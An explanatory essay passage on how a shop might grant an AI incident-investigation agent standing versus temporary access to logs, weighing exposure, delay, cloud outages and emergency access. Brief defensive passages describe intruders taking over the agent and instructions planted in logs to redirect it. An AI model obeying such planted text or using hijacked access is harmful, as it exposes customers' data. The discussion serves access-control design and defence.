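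Refused requests are also worth reading. If the agent asked for the recommendation service's logs after finding a busy database, its scope may be too narrow. A request for payroll logs during a checkout outage is harder to explain, and the journal may show whether the request followed something the agent had read in a log.

The shop needs to keep its record of requests long enough to compare several incidents, but it can delete the results much sooner. A customer can't always set different retention periods for the two. In CloudWatch investigations, AWS deletes the assistant's audit messages along with the findings, so a customer who chooses seven-day retention to protect personal data also has only seven days to review what the assistant did.

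## When is temporary access better than standing access?

To give its agent access for one investigation at a time, the shop had to set up an access broker and a query proxy, write rules for each alert and test that revocation worked. Standing access needs only a read-only role, which an administrator sets up once. Temporary access is therefore better only if its benefits outweigh the extra work and the extra ways an investigation can fail.

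### The case for temporary access

An intruder who takes control of an agent with standing access can read production data at any time until somebody notices. If the agent has temporary access, the intruder can read that data only while an incident is open.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google want agents to receive access "only on-demand", mainly for reliability. They warn that one bad prompt to an agent using its developers' standing credentials could bring down systems that serve the whole world. That danger comes from permission to make changes, so it is a weaker argument against standing access that is truly read-only. But some roles described as read-only also allow changes, including Azure SRE Agent's.

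Temporary access can also fit the task more closely, which is why Surapani and colleagues prefer it to broad credentials issued in advance. A standing role has to cover every incident the company can foresee, so it is too broad for any one of them. The broker can base a temporary grant on the alert and adjust it as evidence comes in. For example, once the traces pointed to the payment service, the broker could have removed access to the stock logs at the next renewal.

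Temporary access also makes misuse easier to spot. An agent with temporary access should not be able to search the payment logs at 03:00 on a night with no incident, so a single successful search is reason enough to investigate. With standing access, the same search might be harmless background work.

### The case for standing access

An agent with standing access can start reading as soon as an alert fires. *Apono integration for Grafana* (Avner, 2026) describes how Apono's broker can control access to the data behind Grafana, which engineers use to view metrics and logs. Avner works for Apono, which sells temporary access, but acknowledges that companies design "always-on" access for speed, so that engineers can see the data immediately in a critical incident.

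Standing access also lets an agent look for problems that nobody has reported, whereas an agent that can read only after an incident opens depends on something else to detect it. Google's Detectr system reads social media posts, support requests and forum messages, groups related complaints and reports likely outages. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it was the main way the responsible teams learned of many outages, and it has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption. This is Google's own account, and Detectr reads complaints rather than production logs. It is a good reason to give some system continuous access to some data, but not to give an investigation agent access to every log.

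An agent may also need to learn how the services connect and what normal behaviour looks like. Some connections appear only occasionally, such as when a monthly billing program runs. An agent that reads only during incidents mostly sees the system when it is broken, and may mistake an ordinary monthly peak for a fault.

Finally, standing access has fewer parts that can fail. Surapani and colleagues consider time limits less urgent for a single company that runs one agent with a fixed set of tools and no sub-agents. They think the essential steps for such a company are to give the agent a verifiable identity and check each request.

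They also warn that heavy controls can drive people to set up agents outside the official system, using shared keys or their own logins. If engineers find the broker too slow, the company could end up with standing access it doesn't know about.

### What a two-minute limit implies for approval

Google's AI Alert, the read-only system that gathers evidence about each alert, normally has about two minutes to finish. It intercepts the alert before it reaches an engineer, so nobody is working on the incident yet. An approver would have to interrupt other work, or wake up, and then judge the request without the evidence the agent is supposed to collect. If approval took five minutes, it would last more than twice as long as the time the agent has for the whole job.

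A person therefore can't approve each investigation of this kind. The company has to choose between standing access and an automatic grant.

An automatic grant that took five seconds would use about 4 per cent of the two minutes. Checking every query would also add little time. Surapani and colleagues say a detailed policy check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The highest average in Clark and colleagues' tests was 28 reads. At 200 milliseconds each, checks on that many reads would add less than six seconds, even if the agent sent the queries one after another.

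Before an agent changes anything at Google, a separate control system automatically checks that the action concerns an open incident. If the risk looks high, the system sends the request to a person. A broker could treat reads the same way, granting routine ones and passing unusual ones to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how AI Alert gets its read access, so it's unclear whether Google handles reads this way.

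Granting access automatically when an alert fires gives the agent its data almost immediately and still limits exposure, because the agent has no access between incidents. But automatic grants don't help an agent that looks for problems before an alert, and the only human judgement involved is what people put into the rule beforehand.

### Exposure and delay over a year

The benefit of temporary access depends on how often the agent works. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's agent carries out 120 investigations a year, each lasting 45 minutes. With temporary access, it can read production data for 90 hours a year, about 1 per cent of the 8,760 hours that standing access allows.

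Someone who takes over the agent at a random moment therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of finding its access active. The chance is much higher for an intruder who can wait. Investigations start every 73 hours on average, so an intruder who stays hidden for a week can expect to see two or three. If incidents happen at random, the chance of seeing none that week is about 10 per cent. Temporary access helps most when the intruder has only a copied credential, which soon expires, or when the company detects the intrusion quickly.

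Temporary access has a greater benefit when its scope is narrow. Suppose the shop has 30 services and each temporary grant covers the logs of three. In the table, one service-hour means that the agent can read one service's logs for one hour.

| Access | Logs of all 30 services | Logs of 3 services |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, 8,760 hours | 262,800 service-hours | 26,280 service-hours |
| Temporary, 90 hours | 2,700 service-hours | 270 service-hours |

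This count overstates the benefit of temporary access, because harm doesn't rise steadily with time. A program can copy many log lines in 45 minutes, and an intruder who has copied them gains little from another year of access to the same lines.

A time limit does little to protect an agent from text that an attacker has planted in the logs. If the agent runs 120 investigations a year and one in 60 involves planted text, it encounters that text twice a year with either temporary or standing access. Standing access adds to the risk only if the agent also reads logs between incidents.

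Most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to approve access. Five-minute approvals would add 10 hours of waiting a year across all investigations, whereas five-second automatic grants would add 10 minutes. The checkout investigation took seven minutes, and a five-minute approval would have extended it to twelve.

The shop can compare the two costs in euros. Suppose an hour of outage costs €12,000, a breach through the agent would cost €2 million, and every minute of waiting prolongs an outage by a minute. Approvals by a person would then cost €120,000 a year and automatic grants €2,000. To break even, approvals would have to reduce the yearly chance of a breach by 6 percentage points, and automatic grants by 0.1 points.

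Few companies could estimate their chance of a breach that precisely. But whatever the chance, the delay from a five-minute approval costs 60 times as much as the delay from a five-second grant, so a company should reserve human approval for data that is much more sensitive than the rest. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the broker and the cost of delayed investigations when it fails.

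### When the access system fails

Suppose the broker is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If its failures were unrelated to the shop's other incidents, they would affect about one investigation in 1,000, or one every eight years or so at 120 investigations a year. But the broker may well depend on the same cloud as the services the agent investigates, so both can fail together.

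An agent that needed temporary AWS credentials could have been unable to get them on the night of 19 October 2025, when a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region cut off access to its DynamoDB database service. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the token service had errors and delays in that region for 88 minutes that night and another 88 the next morning. During roughly the first of these periods, some customers also couldn't sign in to AWS's console.

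If every request for a new credential had failed for 88 minutes, an agent would have spent 73 minutes without access if it started with a fresh 15-minute credential, or 28 minutes with a fresh one-hour credential. The real effect was probably smaller, because AWS reported more errors than usual rather than a complete failure. A broker that could use the token service in another region might have avoided the problem.

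Standing access through an AWS role has the same weakness, because the agent's credentials still expire. They may last for hours, though, so the agent is less likely to need new ones during a short failure.

Permanent credentials could fail too. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not use AWS user credentials to query Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, because a defect made Redshift rely on the permission system in Northern Virginia. Customers who logged in with accounts inside Redshift could still run queries outside Northern Virginia.

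Expired credentials also prolonged the outage for some Redshift customers. When machines in Redshift clusters couldn't renew their credentials, AWS's automation tried to replace the machines, but AWS was having trouble starting new ones. AWS restored the last of these clusters more than a day after the token service first recovered. A company that uses short-lived credentials should therefore check what its software does when a renewal fails. For an investigation agent, the safest response is to keep its findings, report that it has lost access and try again later.

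On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's Service Control, which checks requests against Google Cloud's policies, crashed around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced on a status page by its customer Ventrata, says that one region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover fully. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* traces the outage to a failure of authorisation, the step that decides what an identity may do, and explains that services could no longer authenticate to the other Google services they relied on. GitLab's *Incident Review* lists Google's permission system among more than 40 affected services.

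Standing access would have been little help in that outage because the system that checks permissions had crashed, which can stop both standing and temporary access from working. Temporary access is more fragile than standing access when the service that issues credentials fails.

The evidence may also be unavailable. Google's public status system was down, so Google posted its first report about an hour after the crashes began. The outage also affected some customers' monitoring.

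An outage can also lock out the people who approve access. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Its customer dashboard mostly kept working, but most users couldn't log in because the login page relied on Turnstile, a bot-detection component that had failed. If the shop's approvers had to log in through a similar page, they couldn't approve anything even if the broker was running.

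### Emergency access

A company that relies on a broker needs another way to reach its data when the broker fails. Engineers often call this break-glass access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

The emergency route must not depend on the component that has failed. In an outage on 12 June 2025, Cloudflare lost an emergency override for disconnecting WARP, software that sends a device's traffic through Cloudflare's network. The override depended on Workers KV, a data store that had failed. Akamai, which sells cloud services, describes a similar problem in the October AWS outage. Companies had instructions for moving their systems by hand, but the instructions required AWS's own interfaces to be working.

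The shop should give emergency access to its engineers rather than to the agent. Engineers can investigate without the agent, as they did before the shop had one. If the agent could use an emergency credential whenever the broker didn't respond, it would in effect have standing access again. An attacker could also unlock the credential by overloading the broker.

The emergency credential could be a read-only login to the metrics, deployment history and recent logs of the most important services, without access to customers' records. The shop should store it where engineers can reach it without the broker or the usual login page. Any use should alert the security team, and the shop should replace the credential afterwards. Keeping a copy of the main metrics with a second provider would help in an outage like Google's, when a login to the failed cloud may be useless.

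Engineers should be able to use this route when the broker returns wrong answers as well as when it returns none. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond properly. During the October outage, the system returned invalid answers, and the Support Center blocked legitimate users. Similarly, the shop's broker might wrongly report that no incident is open, and engineers would still lack access if they could override it only when it didn't respond.

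Early renewal can keep the agent's access working through a short failure. If the broker issues one-hour credentials but replaces each one after 15 minutes, the agent always has between 45 and 60 minutes left. A complete 88-minute failure would then leave it without access for 28 to 43 minutes, compared with at least 73 minutes if the credentials lasted only 15 minutes. But the longer credentials also take longer to expire after an incident closes, so the broker has to revoke them.

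The shop can test the emergency route by turning off the broker and the usual login during a rehearsal and asking an engineer to find a staged fault.

### Different access for different data

A company can grant standing access to some data and temporary access to other data. Metrics and service health data reveal little about individual customers and provide much of what an agent needs to detect problems and learn normal behaviour. Raw logs are riskier, and customer records, which few investigations need, are more sensitive still.

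The shop could therefore combine three arrangements. The table continues the illustrative example and assumes that six of the 120 investigations each need customers' records for five minutes.

| Data | How the agent gets access | Access a year | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics, service health and topology | Standing access | 8,760 hours | None |
| Recent masked logs from the affected services | Automatic grant for each incident | 90 hours | 10 minutes |
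| Customers' records | The on-call engineer and the data's owner approve each request | Half an hour | 1 hour, if each approval takes 10 minutes |

This design also works better when the broker is down, because the agent can still read metrics. In the checkout case, the agent could have reported that failures began at 13:58 and that a rush of customers wasn't the cause. If the shop wanted a person to approve access to logs, the agent could use the metrics while it waited.

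Standing access to metrics carries some risk because the number of orders per hour is commercially sensitive and might be valuable to a competitor or an investor. A shop worried about this could limit the agent's standing access to error rates and response times.

A company that wants an agent to look for problems all the time could use two agents with separate identities. The first would have standing access to metrics and report anything unusual. The second would receive temporary access to logs after the monitoring system or a person opened an incident. Someone who took over the first agent couldn't use it to read logs. Running two agents costs more, and the second may have to repeat some of the first one's work.

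An ordinary program could instead read the logs continuously and give the agent only a summary. It could count each type of error and record which services call each other, without copying any customer's text. Instructions planted in the logs couldn't redirect the program, because it performs only a fixed set of steps. The agent would learn how the services connect without standing access to the logs, but it would miss anything the programmers hadn't thought to count.

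Surapani and colleagues also recommend matching controls to risk. They suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reads, server checks for medium-risk operations, and renewed approval from the owner for high-risk actions. But all their examples of high-risk actions, such as payments and deletions, send something out or change something. A company that followed the examples literally might treat every read as low-risk, including reads of customers' records. For an investigation agent, the sensitivity of the data is a better guide to risk than whether the operation is a read or a write.

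### Which conditions favour each arrangement?

Time limits reduce exposure less when incidents are frequent. If a larger company had 20 investigations a day, each lasting 45 minutes and none overlapping, its agent would have access for 15 hours a day. A time limit would remove less than half of the exposure, although a narrow scope for each incident would still help.

| Condition | Arrangement it favours | Reason |
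|---|---|---|
| The data contains no personal information, secrets or text from outsiders | Standing | A leak would do little harm |
| The agent has to detect problems before an alert fires | Standing, for metrics | No incident exists yet to justify a grant |
| One company runs one agent with a few fixed tools | Standing may be enough | There are few handovers to control |
| The company can't keep a broker running reliably | Standing, with a narrow scope | A failed broker would block investigations |
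| Logs contain customers' text or personal data | Temporary, with automatic grants | Access ends between incidents, with little delay |
| Incidents are rare | Temporary | A time limit removes nearly all the exposure |
| An outside supplier runs the agent, or several agents share the work | Temporary | More people and systems could misuse the access |
| A few investigations need customers' records | Temporary, with approval by people | The delay affects few incidents |

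Several conditions often apply at once. The mixed design would suit an online shop that has rare incidents and an agent that watches for problems. A small company whose logs contain only error codes and machine names might reasonably keep standing access and spend its time narrowing the agent's role and recording what it reads.

A company that buys a ready-made agent may have less choice. With AWS DevOps Agent, the mixed design would mean editing the role to turn log access on and off. Unless the customer automates that step, it may take longer than an approval would.

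### What do the measurements show?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-written suggestions about the likely cause of an incident reduced the average time Google takes to bring incidents under control by 10 per cent. They measured this in an A/B test, which compares incidents with and without a feature. They also report that dashboards that gather evidence for each incident cut the average time by about 44 per cent for the incidents the dashboards support. They don't describe how they measured the 44 per cent reduction, so the 10 per cent figure is stronger evidence.

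Both figures measure the value of help from AI, and neither compares temporary with standing access, but they do suggest how much a delay could matter. If an incident normally takes an hour to bring under control, a 10 per cent improvement saves six minutes. A five-minute wait for approval could cancel most of that benefit if nobody made progress in the meantime, while a five-second wait would hardly affect it.

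Avner writes that organisations using Apono with Grafana report faster investigations and less damage if someone steals a credential, but gives no figures for either. The claim about speed compares Apono's grants with waiting for an administrator to change permissions by hand. Apono may well be faster than that, but this doesn't show that temporary access is faster than standing access, which involves no wait. Permissions that expire sooner probably do limit the damage from a stolen credential.

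A useful test would have to measure more than speed. Surapani and colleagues propose at least nine properties for evaluating how a system authorises agents. Four of them concern delegation:

- whether the system keeps a record of who authorised whom
- whether access narrows at each handover
- whether the system rejects permissions that are out of date or too wide
- whether it stops outsiders from borrowing the agent's authority

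The other five are how well the system detects harmful combinations of permitted reads, how complete the audit records are, what share of legitimate requests the system wrongly refuses, how much delay it adds, and how well it resists attackers who adapt.

They emphasise wrongly refused requests because studies almost always leave them out. A system that refused everything would stop every attack but make the agent useless. A test of an investigation agent should also record whether the agent found the right cause, because one refused search could lead it to blame the wrong service.

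In one proposed test scenario, a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before that point should succeed, and a query at 50 minutes should fail. The test also covers what happens to a query already running when the user withdraws permission, and whether the agent can reuse a credential it has saved.

Researchers could compare the arrangements by giving the same agent the same staged failures under standing access, automatic grants, human approval and the mixed design. Some runs should include planted text, and others should take place while the broker is down.

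A company like the shop couldn't learn much from its real incidents alone. It might assign 60 of its 120 investigations to each of two arrangements. If the standard deviation of repair times were about equal to their average, which is plausible when some incidents take minutes and others hours, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 18 per cent of the average repair time. A real 10 per cent effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. Breaches are much rarer than incidents, so a single company would have even less chance of measuring an effect on them.
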